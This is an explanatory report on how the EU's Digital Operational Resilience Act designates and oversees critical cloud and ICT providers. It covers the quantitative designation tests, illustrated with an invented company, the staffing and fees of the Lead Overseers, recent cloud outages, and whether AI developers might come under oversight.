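# On-site oversight of critical cloud and ICT providers under the EU Digital Operational Resilience Act

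## What DORA is and why it reaches cloud providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, is the European Union's law on technology risk in finance. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Most of its rules bind "financial entities", which include banks, insurers, investment firms and other regulated firms. These firms must keep their information and communication technology (ICT) running and restore it quickly when it fails. A separate part of the law covers the companies that supply that technology. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA), can jointly designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. One of the three then becomes that supplier's Lead Overseer and can demand information, investigate records and inspect premises. The 19 critical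 providers that the authorities named in November 2025 include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft.

### How banks came to depend on a few clouds

A cloud provider rents out computing capacity over a network. It owns the buildings and servers, and customers pay for the processing power, storage or software they use. The industry calls the largest providers "hyperscale". Their data centres hold so many servers that a customer can add or drop capacity within minutes. A hyperscale provider groups its data centres into regions, such as London or Northern Virginia, and divides each region into availability zones, which are meant to fail independently. Thousands of customers share the same machines and control software.

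Few companies operate at this scale. In October 2025, the trade publication Retail Banker International cited estimates that AWS held up to 30% of the world cloud market, Microsoft about 20% and Google 13%. Together, these three American firms would hold up to about 63%.

Banks moved to cloud providers for commercial reasons. The recitals of DORA (European Parliament and Council, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, 2022), which explain the law's purpose, list lower costs, competition, customer demand and the ability to expand a service quickly. They also describe how digital systems had already spread into payments, securities settlement, trading, lending and the handling of insurance claims. Leaving a cloud provider is harder than joining one because a bank that has built its software around the provider's databases and tools must rewrite much of it to move.

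When many banks choose the same hyperscale cloud provider, a single fault can stop many of them at once. Each bank's choice may still be sensible on its own, since the provider may well run servers more reliably than a small bank could. The EU has roughly 22,000 financial entities. The European Parliament and Council cited a 2020 warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, that a local cyber incident at any one of these entities could spread to the rest.

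### What an outage looks like

An AWS failure in October 2025 is a well-documented example. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the company's Northern Virginia region. The fault was in the software that maintains the region's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a name into a numerical address. Several copies of one program update these entries. One copy had fallen far behind and wrote an outdated plan for the entries over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the plan the first had just put into use. This left an empty entry for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely, so new connections to it failed.

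Engineers restored the entry within about two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it stalled when it tried to re-register them all at once. Customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until the early afternoon. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

The outage affected financial firms far from Virginia. TechInformed listed Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain among those affected, along with the payment app Venmo. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, added Bank of Scotland and Royal Bank of Scotland. Weiss (2025), in *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*, reported trouble at a crypto exchange and an online broker. AWS named no banks in its account, but it described one way a regional fault can spread. For about an hour and a half, some users of its Redshift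 data service in every region could not run queries because the software checked their credentials through an interface in Virginia.

Almost exactly a year later, on 20 October 2026, Google Cloud's London region failed. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) traced the failure to an underground cable fault that cut the main power supply to one data centre, followed by a misconfigured controller that did not properly check the state of the circuit breakers. Services suffered for about six hours. The outage disrupted services including card payments and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, and Lloyds and HSBC customers also had difficulties. The bank ING also had a disruption that day, but told the German press agency dpa that it had nothing to do with Google, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's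 *Cloud-Dienste gestört*.

Finding the two faults would have required different kinds of examination. The AWS defect was in the timing of software updates, so a visitor walking through the Virginia data centres could not have seen it. The Google fault involved electrical equipment at a particular site, but finding the error in the controller would still have meant reading its configuration.

### How often third parties are the cause

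The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the first annual count under DORA, covers 3,383 major incidents, meaning those with a high adverse impact on systems that support a financial entity's critical or important functions. A failure at a third party caused 29% of these incidents, or roughly 980.

That figure covers more than cloud failures, because the authorities counted other financial firms and infrastructure operators as third parties, along with ICT suppliers. Each affected firm also files its own report, so one breakdown at a shared supplier can produce dozens of incidents. Two of the events behind the year's peaks did not originate with a commercial cloud provider. In February a hardware fault stopped TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about ten hours, and in April a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The total also excludes about 15% of notified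 incidents because they lacked a final report.

Most of the incidents did little harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and less than 18% affected other financial firms. The ESAs gave no separate figure for critical providers. They plan to get closer to one by linking incident reports to the register of information, the list of ICT contracts that each financial entity must keep. For now, the argument for overseeing large cloud providers rests more on how many firms depend on them, and on outages such as those of 2025 and 2026, than on incident statistics.

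### The position before DORA

Before DORA applied, EU financial supervisors had no general mandate over cloud companies and reached them through the banks that were their customers. Supervisors relied mainly on outsourcing guidelines that the EBA issued in 2019. When a bank outsourced a critical or important function, the guidelines called on it to secure a contractual right to access the supplier's premises, systems and data, and to audit them without restriction. The contract had to give the bank's supervisor the same rights. EU banking law also let supervisors question and visit firms to which a bank had outsourced work, as part of supervising that bank.

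Auditing a hyperscale cloud is a large job for one customer, and hosting every bank's auditors separately would take up much of the provider's time. The guidelines therefore allowed pooled audits, in which several customers of the same provider agree on what to examine, send one team, and share the findings. The team may come from an outside firm. Banks could also use certificates and audit reports supplied by the provider, but for critical functions the EBA did not want them to rely on these alone over time.

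The European Parliament and Council thought this too weak, partly because of problems with the contracts. Cloud providers sell standardised services to all kinds of customers, and financial entities often had difficulty negotiating terms that met their regulatory duties. They also had trouble using their access and audit rights "even when the latter are enshrined in their contractual arrangements". Many contracts did not let them adequately monitor what the provider subcontracted. The legislators did not say how often providers had refused or obstructed audits, so the recitals are better evidence of what they believed than of the scale of the problem.

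The other reasons would hold even if every contract were perfect. A contractual audit examines only the service that one bank or group buys. If a bank in Austria and an insurer in Spain depend on the same cloud, each supervisor can ask whether its own firm has managed the risk, but neither is responsible for judging what would happen if both firms and several hundred others lost the service at the same time. Pooled audits spread the cost but do not create a public body with that responsibility. The European Parliament and Council made a similar point when they found that the 2019 guidelines, and ESMA's similar 2021 guidelines on cloud outsourcing, did not sufficiently address the systemic risk from a small number of critical suppliers. They added that national supervisors lacked the mandates and tools to understand those dependencies.

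DORA is a financial-sector law, but it also reaches cloud providers. General EU cybersecurity law already covered these providers, but no EU-wide authority oversaw digital companies across all sectors. Legislators therefore put cloud providers that serve the financial sector under DORA's oversight, to complement the general rules.

### History and structure

In April 2019, the three supervisory authorities jointly asked for an EU law on ICT risk in finance. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, as part of a package that also included rules for crypto-asset markets. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 14 December 2022. According to the European Parliament's *Digital finance*, the regulation entered into force on 16 January 2023 and applied from 17 January 2025, which gave firms and authorities two years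 to prepare.

Most of DORA consists of duties for financial entities. They must manage their ICT risk, with their boards responsible for it, and test their systems, in some cases through simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years. They must send a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must also put specified rights and obligations into their contracts with ICT suppliers, which continues the contractual route of 2019 in a firmer legal form. They may also exchange intelligence about threats. DORA adds the oversight of critical providers to these rules, and it is the only part in which an EU authority deals directly with the supplier.

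### Oversight and supervision

"Oversight" is narrower here than "supervision". A bank needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can set conditions for that licence, examine the whole business, including its capital and management, and ultimately withdraw the licence. A cloud provider needs no such licence to sell computing to banks, so, as the Austrian Financial Market Authority explains on its *DORA* page, there is none to withdraw if a critical provider fails to carry out the Lead Overseer's recommendations.

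The subject matter is narrower too. A Lead Overseer assesses how the provider manages the ICT risk it may pose to financial entities, and has no general authority over its prices, solvency or other business. The European Parliament and Council also wanted to preserve the confidentiality and security of the provider's non-financial customers. An AI developer that rents servers from the provider is normally one of those customers.

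Financial entities stay fully responsible for monitoring their suppliers even when those suppliers are under oversight, according to the FMA, and must take account of the risks that a Lead Overseer identifies. If a firm does not take adequate account of them, its own supervisor, called the competent authority, can as a last resort require it to suspend some or all of its use of the provider. The strongest measure against a provider therefore still works through its customers, as it did before DORA. The main change is that an EU body can now gather its own evidence at the provider.

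### The second question: AI training

That ability to gather evidence has drawn interest from outside finance, because the same companies rent out the machines on which developers train AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach that number in less than twelve days. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the compute figures also come mainly from them, since they hold the relevant records. A developer that wished to avoid the obligations attached to the threshold would have a reason to report a low number.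 Some people therefore want inspectors to be able to check the figures at the data centres where training takes place, and DORA is an existing law under which a public authority can enter a cloud provider's premises.

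## How a provider is designated as critical

The three supervisory authorities designate critical providers using data that financial entities report about their own contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities first collected these data, then assessed how critical each provider was, and then gave those they had judged critical a chance to reply. Article 31 of DORA, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, sets out the procedure, and a later Commission regulation sets the numerical thresholds.

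### The registers of information

The registers cover all contracts for ICT services, which DORA defines as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The definition includes cloud computing, software, data analytics and rented hardware, but excludes traditional analogue telephone services. A banking group keeps a register for each firm and another for the whole group.

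The register must identify which contracts support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the firm's financial performance, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. At a bank, this would normally include processing payments but not booking meeting rooms. Each firm classifies its own functions, and the thresholds count only services that support critical or important ones. A bank that classifies too few functions as critical or important therefore understates the importance of its suppliers.

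Firms report to their competent authority at least once a year on their new ICT contracts, the types of supplier and the functions involved. They must also provide the full register on request. Under Article 31, competent authorities send the yearly reports in aggregated form to the Oversight Forum, a committee of the ESAs and national supervisors. Aggregated reports would not be enough to calculate one supplier's market share, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) requires the ESAs to use data from the registers themselves, along with any other information they hold. The ESAs use the most recent data available during the assessment year or, where applicable, data they received by 31 December of the previous year.

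### The quantitative tests

Article 31 gives the ESAs four criteria:

- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, given the number and total assets of the firms it serves
- the importance of those firms to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the provider would be to replace

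The European Commission divided the designation criteria into 11 narrower tests, six quantitative and five qualitative. A provider must pass all six quantitative tests before the authorities consider the qualitative ones. If the provider belongs to a group, they assess the whole group's services together, so a company cannot stay below a threshold by spreading its contracts among subsidiaries.

Two of the tests depend on official labels for banks. A global systemically important institution (G-SII) is a bank whose failure could damage the world financial system. Other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs) are banks whose failure could damage a national economy or that of the EU. Supervisors score each O-SII's importance. The law also singles out four kinds of market infrastructure: trading venues, central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee trades), central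 securities depositories (which record who owns securities) and trade repositories (which store data on derivatives trades).

The table applies the six tests to an invented company, Alder Cloud. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses assumed totals of 5,000 banks in the EU and €40 trillion in combined bank assets. Every figure refers to services that support critical or important functions.

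| Quantitative test | Threshold | Alder Cloud | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms served | At least 10% of the firms in one category | 600 of 5,000 banks, or 12% | Pass |
| Share of assets held by those firms | At least 10% of the category's total assets | €5.2 trillion of €40 trillion, or 13% | Pass |
| Systemically important banks served | One G-SII, or three O-SIIs, or one O-SII with a score above 3,000 | No G-SII and two O-SIIs, one of which scores 3,200 | Pass |
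| Other systemic firms served | One systemic market infrastructure of the four kinds, or three other systemic non-banks | One systemic central counterparty | Pass |
| Firms with no alternative provider of sufficient capacity | At least 10% of the firms in a category | 150 of 5,000 banks, or 3% | Pass, through the next test |
| Firms for which moving to another provider is highly difficult | At least 10% of the firms in a category | 550 of 5,000 banks, or 11% | Pass |

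A provider that reaches 10% on either of the last two tests passes both. Alder therefore moves on to the qualitative assessment even though most of its customers could find another supplier.

Alder would fail the test if its figures were slightly different. It would fail if the same 600 banks held €3.6 trillion, because their share of assets would be 9%. It would also fail if only 450 banks found it highly difficult to move. Those 450 would be three-quarters of Alder's bank customers, but the test uses their share of all 5,000 banks, which is 9%.

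Because a provider must pass every test, a company that served every bank in the EU would fail if it had no systemic customers outside banking. But DORA has 20 categories of financial entity, and 10% of a small category can be very few firms. In a category of 15 firms, two customers are enough to pass the test by number, and if they are large, they may also hold 10% of the assets.

### The qualitative tests

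For providers that pass the first step, the authorities turn to five questions without numerical thresholds:

- How severely would the loss of the service affect the firms that use it, and how many firms would it affect?
- Does the provider depend on the same subcontractors for services that support critical or important functions?
- Do the firms that rely on the provider also depend on one another?
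- Is the service itself critical to what those firms do?
- Is there a lack of real alternatives, for example because the market has few suppliers or the technology is proprietary?

The criterion on critical or important functions has no separate numerical test. The European Commission considered one unnecessary because the six numerical tests already count only services that support such functions.

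The qualitative step leaves the ESAs considerable discretion. They could reach different conclusions about two suppliers with the same market shares if one runs a bank's payment system and the other stores records that the bank could do without for a week. If they find that a provider is critical, however, the regulation requires them to designate it, whether or not the provider agrees.

None of the 11 tests measures computing capacity, whether in chips, servers, electricity use or arithmetic operations. The authorities consider a provider's size only through the financial firms that depend on it. A company that rented out a data centre of 100,000 AI chips to one developer for training, and had no financial customers, would score zero on all six quantitative tests. A much smaller software company could pass all six if enough banks and a systemic central counterparty used its product. AWS,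 Google Cloud and Microsoft are under oversight because banks depend on them, and the AI training in their data centres was not a factor.

### Notice, reply and decision

The choice of Lead Overseer depends on which sector's firms hold the most assets among the provider's customers. When the assessment points towards designation, the Lead Overseer notifies the provider, which then has six weeks to submit a reasoned statement. The provider might argue, for example, that banks have overstated how hard it would be to leave, or that the registers count contracts that have ended. The Lead Overseer must consider the statement and can ask for more information, which the provider must supply within 30 calendar days of the statement's receipt.

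The ESAs make the final decision through their Joint Committee, on a recommendation from the Oversight Forum. They notify the company of its designation and the date oversight will begin, which must be within one month of the notification. The company must tell its financial customers of its designation. If it belongs to a group, it must also name one legal entity as the contact point for the Lead Overseer. Financial entities can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it has an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation.

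The ESAs publish the list of critical providers and must update it every year. ESMA said the authorities carefully reviewed all relevant information, including the companies' statements, before issuing the first list. ESMA did not say how many companies received a notice but avoided designation, so there is no public measure of how often a reply changes the result.

### The first list

The ESAs published the first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), which uses the official abbreviation for critical providers, has 19 names in alphabetical order. It does not give their scores or the services that led to each designation. By main line of business, they fall roughly into five groups:

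| Type of company | Designated providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centre space | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services (FIS), LSEG Data and Risk |

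The categories overlap. The law firm Pinsent Masons grouped NTT with Bloomberg as a data service provider, and IBM sells both cloud services and consulting. Unlike the cloud companies, Equinix and InterXion mainly provide buildings, power and connections for customers' own servers. Their inclusion shows that a company can be critical to finance without running its customers' software.

The list of critical providers names the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but the American companies for Bloomberg, FIS and Kyndryl. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the regime would give regulators over cloud providers.

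Some commentators also questioned the list's omissions. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, thought some unlisted providers could arguably meet the four criteria, and noted that a global outage had occurred the day the list came out. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, found the named companies largely predictable and was more struck that providers not on the list had recently had disruptive incidents.

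The ESAs may have been right to leave a company off the list even if it has an outage. Its customers might make up less than 10% of any category, or might use it only for functions that are not critical. It might also serve banks through another supplier, which makes it harder to identify from the banks' direct contracts. Morgan Lewis suggested that overseers could examine such companies more closely by assessing how designated providers manage their subcontractors.

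The list does not appear to have changed since. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* still listed 19 providers in May 2026. In early December 2026, more than a year after the first list, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* referred to the same 19 and mentioned no update.

### Exemptions

Four kinds of provider cannot be designated, however many financial firms depend on them:

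- **Financial entities that supply ICT services to other financial entities.** A bank that sells payment software to smaller banks is an example. Financial supervisors already oversee it, and they are expected to take account of the risk it poses to its customers.
- **Suppliers within a financial group.** This covers companies that mainly serve their own group, such as a bank's technology subsidiary. The legislators relied on existing checks on risk across the group.
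- **Purely national suppliers.** The supplier must provide ICT services in only one member state, to financial entities that are active only there. A single customer with business in a second country would take it outside the exemption.
- **Suppliers under central bank oversight.** The exemption applies where that oversight supports the tasks of the European System of Central Banks, which include keeping payment systems running smoothly.

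The first three exemptions could leave out a company on which many firms depend. For instance, a bank's technology subsidiary might serve hundreds of branches and affiliates. Supervisors can still examine the risk through the financial firms that use such a supplier, but the Lead Overseer's powers do not apply to it.

### Applying to become a critical provider

A company that is not on the list can ask the ESAs to designate it. According to EIOPA's oversight page, this opt-in procedure lets a provider submit relevant facts to the authorities outside the yearly assessment. The applicant pays a fixed fee of €50,000 and receives an answer within six months after the authorities formally receive the application. It can first send them an informal draft to check that the documents are complete. An applicant that belongs to a group must describe the services of the whole group.

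The application rules reproduced by Springlex (2025) require details of the applicant's financial customers, including each customer's type and the location where it receives the service. The applicant must also submit a self-assessment and, where the information is available, list the designated critical providers that rely on its services. This list could reveal dependencies that are not obvious from banks' own contracts.

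It is unclear whether a provider that fails a quantitative test could be designated by opting in. DORA's recitals offer the opt-in to providers that the criteria do not automatically bring in, which suggests some flexibility. However, EIOPA says that the authorities will assess applicants against the usual criteria and the additional information they submit. The Commission's regulation requires providers to pass all six quantitative tests and makes no exception for those that opt in.

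A provider might accept the cost and scrutiny because designation could reassure banks that are deciding whether to buy from it. Those banks would still have to do their own checks.

### How an AI developer could qualify

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet provides a digital service on an ongoing basis, so it fits DORA's definition of an ICT provider. A developer that only publishes a model for download probably does not, because a bank could run the model on its own machines or on a rented cloud without any continuing service from the developer.

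The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, which produces text, code or other content. "Significant" banks are mostly the large ones that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly. The figure combines the customers of all developers and includes uses unrelated to critical functions. A model that a bank needs to screen payments for fraud could count towards the thresholds, but one that drafts internal emails would not.

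A developer that served only large banks would not reach 10% of the banking category, because the ECB directly supervises only a little over a hundred of the EU's several thousand banks. If it served all of these significant banks, it might easily pass the test based on assets but fail the one based on the number of firms. It would also need many smaller banks as customers, or a sufficient share of another category, such as trading venues.

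The tests of how hard a provider is to replace could be another obstacle to designation. A bank can switch quickly if its software can send the same request to a rival model, but if it has spent months adjusting and testing an insurance or lending system around one model's behaviour, it may have to repeat much of that work. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the ECB warned in November 2026 of the financial sector's dependence on a few American AI suppliers and advised firms to arrange fallbacks among several providers. Banks that follow this advice will be less exposed to one developer's failure, and that developer will be less likely to meet the threshold.

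Banks may depend on a developer without having a contract with it. Suppose there are 5,000 banks, and three software companies each sell a fraud-detection product to a different group of 200. Each company serves 4% of the banks, well below the threshold. If all three products send transactions to the same AI model, the model's developer supports 600 banks, or 12%, and a failure of its service could disrupt all of them at once.

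Article 31 of DORA requires the ESAs to consider both direct reliance on a provider and reliance through subcontractors, and the European Commission says in its recitals that subcontractors should also be assessed and, where applicable, designated. The formulas for the quantitative tests do not mention indirect customers, though, so the authorities must interpret them in light of those broader provisions. They also need data linking the three software companies to the developer. A similar chain arises when a bank uses a developer's model through a cloud provider that is already on the list, as AWS customers can do with Anthropic's Claude.

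At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, ESA officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, Business Quarter reported. Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. There was no timetable, and the authorities announced no designation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the current list.

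PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) said that oversight could eventually extend to AI companies, while Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) said that supervisors expected it to. The officials' remarks are good evidence of where they expect oversight to go, but they do not establish that any particular developer already passes the six quantitative tests. A developer that wants to be designated sooner could apply through the opt-in procedure, and the ESAs would have to answer within six months.

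## Who carries out the oversight and who pays for it

Each of the 19 critical providers has one Lead Overseer, but national supervisors supply most of the people who examine it. For 2026, the three supervisory authorities had 30 posts between them to oversee the 19 providers. The providers pay for the work through yearly fees.

### Choosing the Lead Overseer

According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide to the regime, the authorities choose a Lead Overseer by adding up the balance sheets of all the financial entities that use the provider. The authority whose sector accounts for the largest share takes the lead. Suppose that Alder Cloud, the invented company from the previous section, has these customers:

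| Authority | Alder's customers in its sector | Combined assets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | 600 banks | €5.2 trillion | 52% |
| EIOPA | 200 insurers and pension funds | €3.0 trillion | 30% |
| ESMA | 900 investment firms, fund managers and market infrastructures | €1.8 trillion | 18% |

The EBA would lead, even though more of Alder's customers belong to ESMA's sector. The amount firms pay Alder makes no difference, and the leading sector does not need a majority of the assets. If banks with €2.4 trillion in assets left Alder, the remaining banks would hold €2.8 trillion. EIOPA would then lead, because its firms would hold €3.0 trillion of the remaining €7.6 trillion, or 39%. Banks have such large balance sheets that the rule tends to make the EBA the lead for suppliers that sell to every part of finance.

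The Lead Overseer is the provider's main contact. It adopts the decisions and recommendations that concern the provider, and it charges the fee.

### The joint examination team

A separate joint examination team works on each provider. Its members come from:

- the three supervisory authorities
- the competent authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers
- the national authorities that supervise the provider under NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, if they choose to take part
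- one national authority from the member state where the provider is established, if it chooses to take part

Article 40 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Ongoing oversight* (2022), requires team members to have expertise in ICT and in operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failures of systems, processes or people. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/420 adds rules on the team's composition and working arrangements. Once the authorities have designated the providers and considered the year's plans, they ask each participating body to nominate staff with the required technical profiles. A member of the Lead Overseer's staff, known as the Lead Overseer coordinator, runs the team.

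The team drafts the provider's annual plan, helps carry out the examinations and drafts recommendations. It cannot adopt them itself.

### From the team to the boards

Suppose the team overseeing Alder finds that the company has never tested whether its payment customers could move to another region during an outage, and drafts a recommendation that it run such a test. The draft goes first to the Joint Oversight Network, where the executive directors of the three authorities, their joint oversight director and senior staff coordinate the work on all providers. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the ECB can send observers.

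It then goes to the Oversight Forum, which brings together the chairs of the three authorities and senior representatives of the national supervisors. The European Commission and the European Systemic Risk Board are among the observers. The Lead Overseer must consult the Forum before it adopts recommendations after an investigation or inspection. The Forum can also compare Alder with the other providers and notice, for example, that several have skipped the same test.

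The Lead Overseer then adopts the recommendation under the authority of its Board of Supervisors, where the heads of the national supervisors vote. Matters that concern all three authorities go to their Joint Committee. The Committee decides on designations, which the three boards also approve, and adopts common benchmarks for critical providers.

This structure gives national supervisors a say at several levels, because they must later deal with the banks that use the provider. It also takes time. In 2025, before any full year of examinations, the authorities held 17 meetings of the Network, four of the Forum and several written votes, according to the EBA's *Single Programming Document* (2026), a draft plan for 2027 to 2029. By 17 January 2028, the European Commission must review how the two bodies work, as part of a wider review of DORA.

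### Why the authorities pooled their staff

DORA makes one authority responsible for each provider, and the legislators gave the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA ten of the 30 posts each. Separate departments at the three authorities would have been a poor fit for this arrangement, because staff numbers were equal but workloads might not be. If the asset rule gave the EBA most of the providers, its ten staff would have had most of the work and those at EIOPA and ESMA would have had little.

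The three authorities set up a single directorate, which began work in October 2024. Its director reports to all three executive directors, and its staff oversee every provider as one team. The EBA called this a first among EU agencies and said the benefits included joint recruitment, a single reporting line, no duplicated work and easier allocation of resources among the authorities over time. The authorities also wanted to treat providers consistently. AWS and Google Cloud sell similar services, so it would be hard to justify holding them to different standards just because their customers' balance sheets led to them being assigned different Lead Overseers.

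The Lead Overseer is still legally responsible. The EBA, as Alder's Lead Overseer, would issue any decision about Alder even if ESMA employed most of the people who had worked on it.

### The yearly cycle

Every year the overseers assess the risks each provider faces and the controls it has. They draw on earlier examinations, incident reports, information about current threats and what national supervisors have learned from the provider's customers. The result determines how closely they examine the provider and which of its services they look at first.

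The authorities then write an annual plan for each provider and send it to that provider. The provider can respond with evidence of how the planned work would affect its customers outside finance and suggest ways to reduce the risk. The authorities also keep an internal three-year plan for all the providers, which they use to set priorities and allocate staff. They monitor providers throughout the year, carry out investigations and inspections where the plan calls for them, and use the findings in the next risk assessment.

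The first complete oversight cycle was due in 2026, according to the Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities' *2026 Work Programme* (2025). The overseers planned to monitor all 19 providers, starting with a "discovery phase" to learn about each one, and to review their contractual arrangements, but to conduct in-depth reviews or on-site inspections only for selected providers. The EBA said the authorities had kept the scope and length of this work to the minimum that would still be useful. It expects providers to complete a first batch of corrections in 2027.

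### How the fees work

The providers pay the full cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024) requires the three authorities to estimate their oversight costs each year, including the costs of designation, examinations, follow-up and committee work. The estimate also includes the costs of national authorities to which they delegate tasks.

They divide this total in proportion to "applicable turnover", which is a provider's EU revenue from ICT services to financial entities. The calculation is:

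annual fee = total estimated cost × (provider's applicable turnover ÷ combined applicable turnover of all critical providers)

Suppose oversight costs €12 million and the providers' combined applicable turnover is €24 billion. If Alder accounts for €3 billion of that turnover, its share is 12.5% and its fee is €1.5 million, or 0.05% of its applicable turnover. A provider with an applicable turnover of €60 million would owe €30,000 under the formula, but it would pay €50,000 because that is the minimum annual fee for every provider.

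Each year's fee is based on audited turnover from two years earlier. For the 2028 fee, a provider must submit its 2026 turnover by the end of 2027 and pay by 30 April 2028. If it does not supply separate figures for its financial customers, the Lead Overseer uses its EU revenue from ICT services to all customers. If the figures do not separate out EU revenue, the Lead Overseer uses worldwide revenue from those services. If the provider separates out neither, the Lead Overseer uses its whole worldwide turnover.

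These fallbacks give providers a strong reason to produce the narrower figure. If Alder earned €15 billion in the EU from customers of all kinds and did not separate out the revenue from financial customers, the combined turnover would rise to €36 billion. Alder's share would be almost 42%, and its fee would rise from €1.5 million to €5 million.

The providers on the first list split the first-year cost equally instead of using the formula. If that cost were the same invented €12 million, each of the 19 would pay about €632,000, whatever its size. A company that joins the list later pays that same first-year amount, reduced in proportion if it joins partway through the year.

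### Staff and budgets

Of the 30 posts, 18 are for administrators (the EU's professional grade), six for assistants and six for contract staff. At the end of 2025, when examinations were about to begin, the EBA had filled six of its ten posts, counting two people who had accepted offers but not yet started.

National supervisors provide more people. The EBA built a shared online workspace for about 30 staff from the three authorities and 90 team members from outside. Many of the outside members work on oversight only part of the time, and the EBA counted the contribution of all 90 as 54 full-time equivalents, an average of 0.6 of a full-time job each.

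For 2026, the authorities thought they needed 84 full-time equivalents for examinations. They could supply 24 themselves and national supervisors 54, which left them six short. The EBA allocated 28 each to monitoring, the review of contracts, and in-depth reviews or inspections. This even split looks more like a planning assumption than a measurement of what each activity requires.

The EBA put the average effort at 4.4 full-time equivalents per provider and described this as limited for companies of such size and complexity. Even that figure seems slightly generous, because it matches the 84 full-time equivalents the authorities needed, divided by 19 providers. The 78 they expected to have would give an average of 4.1.

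Running the system takes another 8 to 11 full-time equivalents, and national supervisors cannot help with that work. The largest task is the annual designation, which took seven full-time equivalents in 2025 and which the EBA expects to take three to five in future. Adding the six missing examiners brings the total gap to 14 to 17. The three authorities asked for nine more posts for 2027 to 2029. Even if they received all nine, they would still be five to eight short, which they hoped to cover through greater efficiency.

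The budget for DORA oversight is hard to isolate. The EBA expected fee income of €6.5 million in 2026 and €11.2 million in 2027, out of total revenue of €64.4 million and €70.3 million. But the fees also pay for supervising some crypto-asset issuers and checking models that banks use for derivatives, so the increase does not show that spending on DORA will nearly double. The EBA's figures also exclude the fees that EIOPA and ESMA collect.

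### Can such small teams oversee a hyperscale cloud?

A hyperscale provider employs far more engineers than the authorities could recruit, and those engineers know its systems first-hand. An examiner who depends on them for explanations may not recognise an incomplete answer. To make up for this, the regime relies mainly on national staff, outside experts and fees that cover the full cost of oversight.

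National staff provide more than two-thirds of the examination effort. They also know what banks use the provider for, which the provider's own engineers may not. However, the EBA found their contributions more volatile than expected. Some national authorities offered as little as a quarter of one person's time, too little for work that needs sustained attention. Inspections that last several weeks are hard to staff with people who have to return to supervising banks.

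Outside experts could fill gaps in specialist knowledge. EBA's *DORA oversight*, the authorities' public page on the regime, describes a pool from which the Oversight Forum can appoint independent experts, whose names the authorities will publish. A specialist in distributed databases, for example, could help the Forum judge whether a finding is serious. But these experts advise the Forum, and Article 40 does not list them as members of an examination team. People with recent knowledge of hyperscale systems are also likely to have worked for one of the few companies that run them, which could make their independence harder to establish.

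Money has not been the main constraint on the number of examiners. The providers can easily afford to pay for more through full cost recovery. Fees pay for the 30 posts, but the authorities cannot create more just by raising the fees, so they had to ask for nine more. The EBA did not receive the reinforcements it had requested for 2026 to 2028. It also described a tight market for ICT experts, and the three authorities asked to convert 11 of their assistant and contract posts into administrator posts so that they could recruit people with the right expertise.

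DORA requires the teams to judge whether the provider has sound and effective procedures for managing risks, so they do not have to match its engineers at everything. They can ask, for instance, how AWS tests changes to its control software and whether it has corrected weaknesses that earlier failures revealed. This is more manageable than finding individual faults. AWS's own staff did not catch the timing fault behind the October 2025 outage before it happened, and four examiners probably would not have either. Article 40 also lets the teams use certificates and audit reports that the provider makes available, so they need not repeat every test, although they then depend on the quality of someone else's work.

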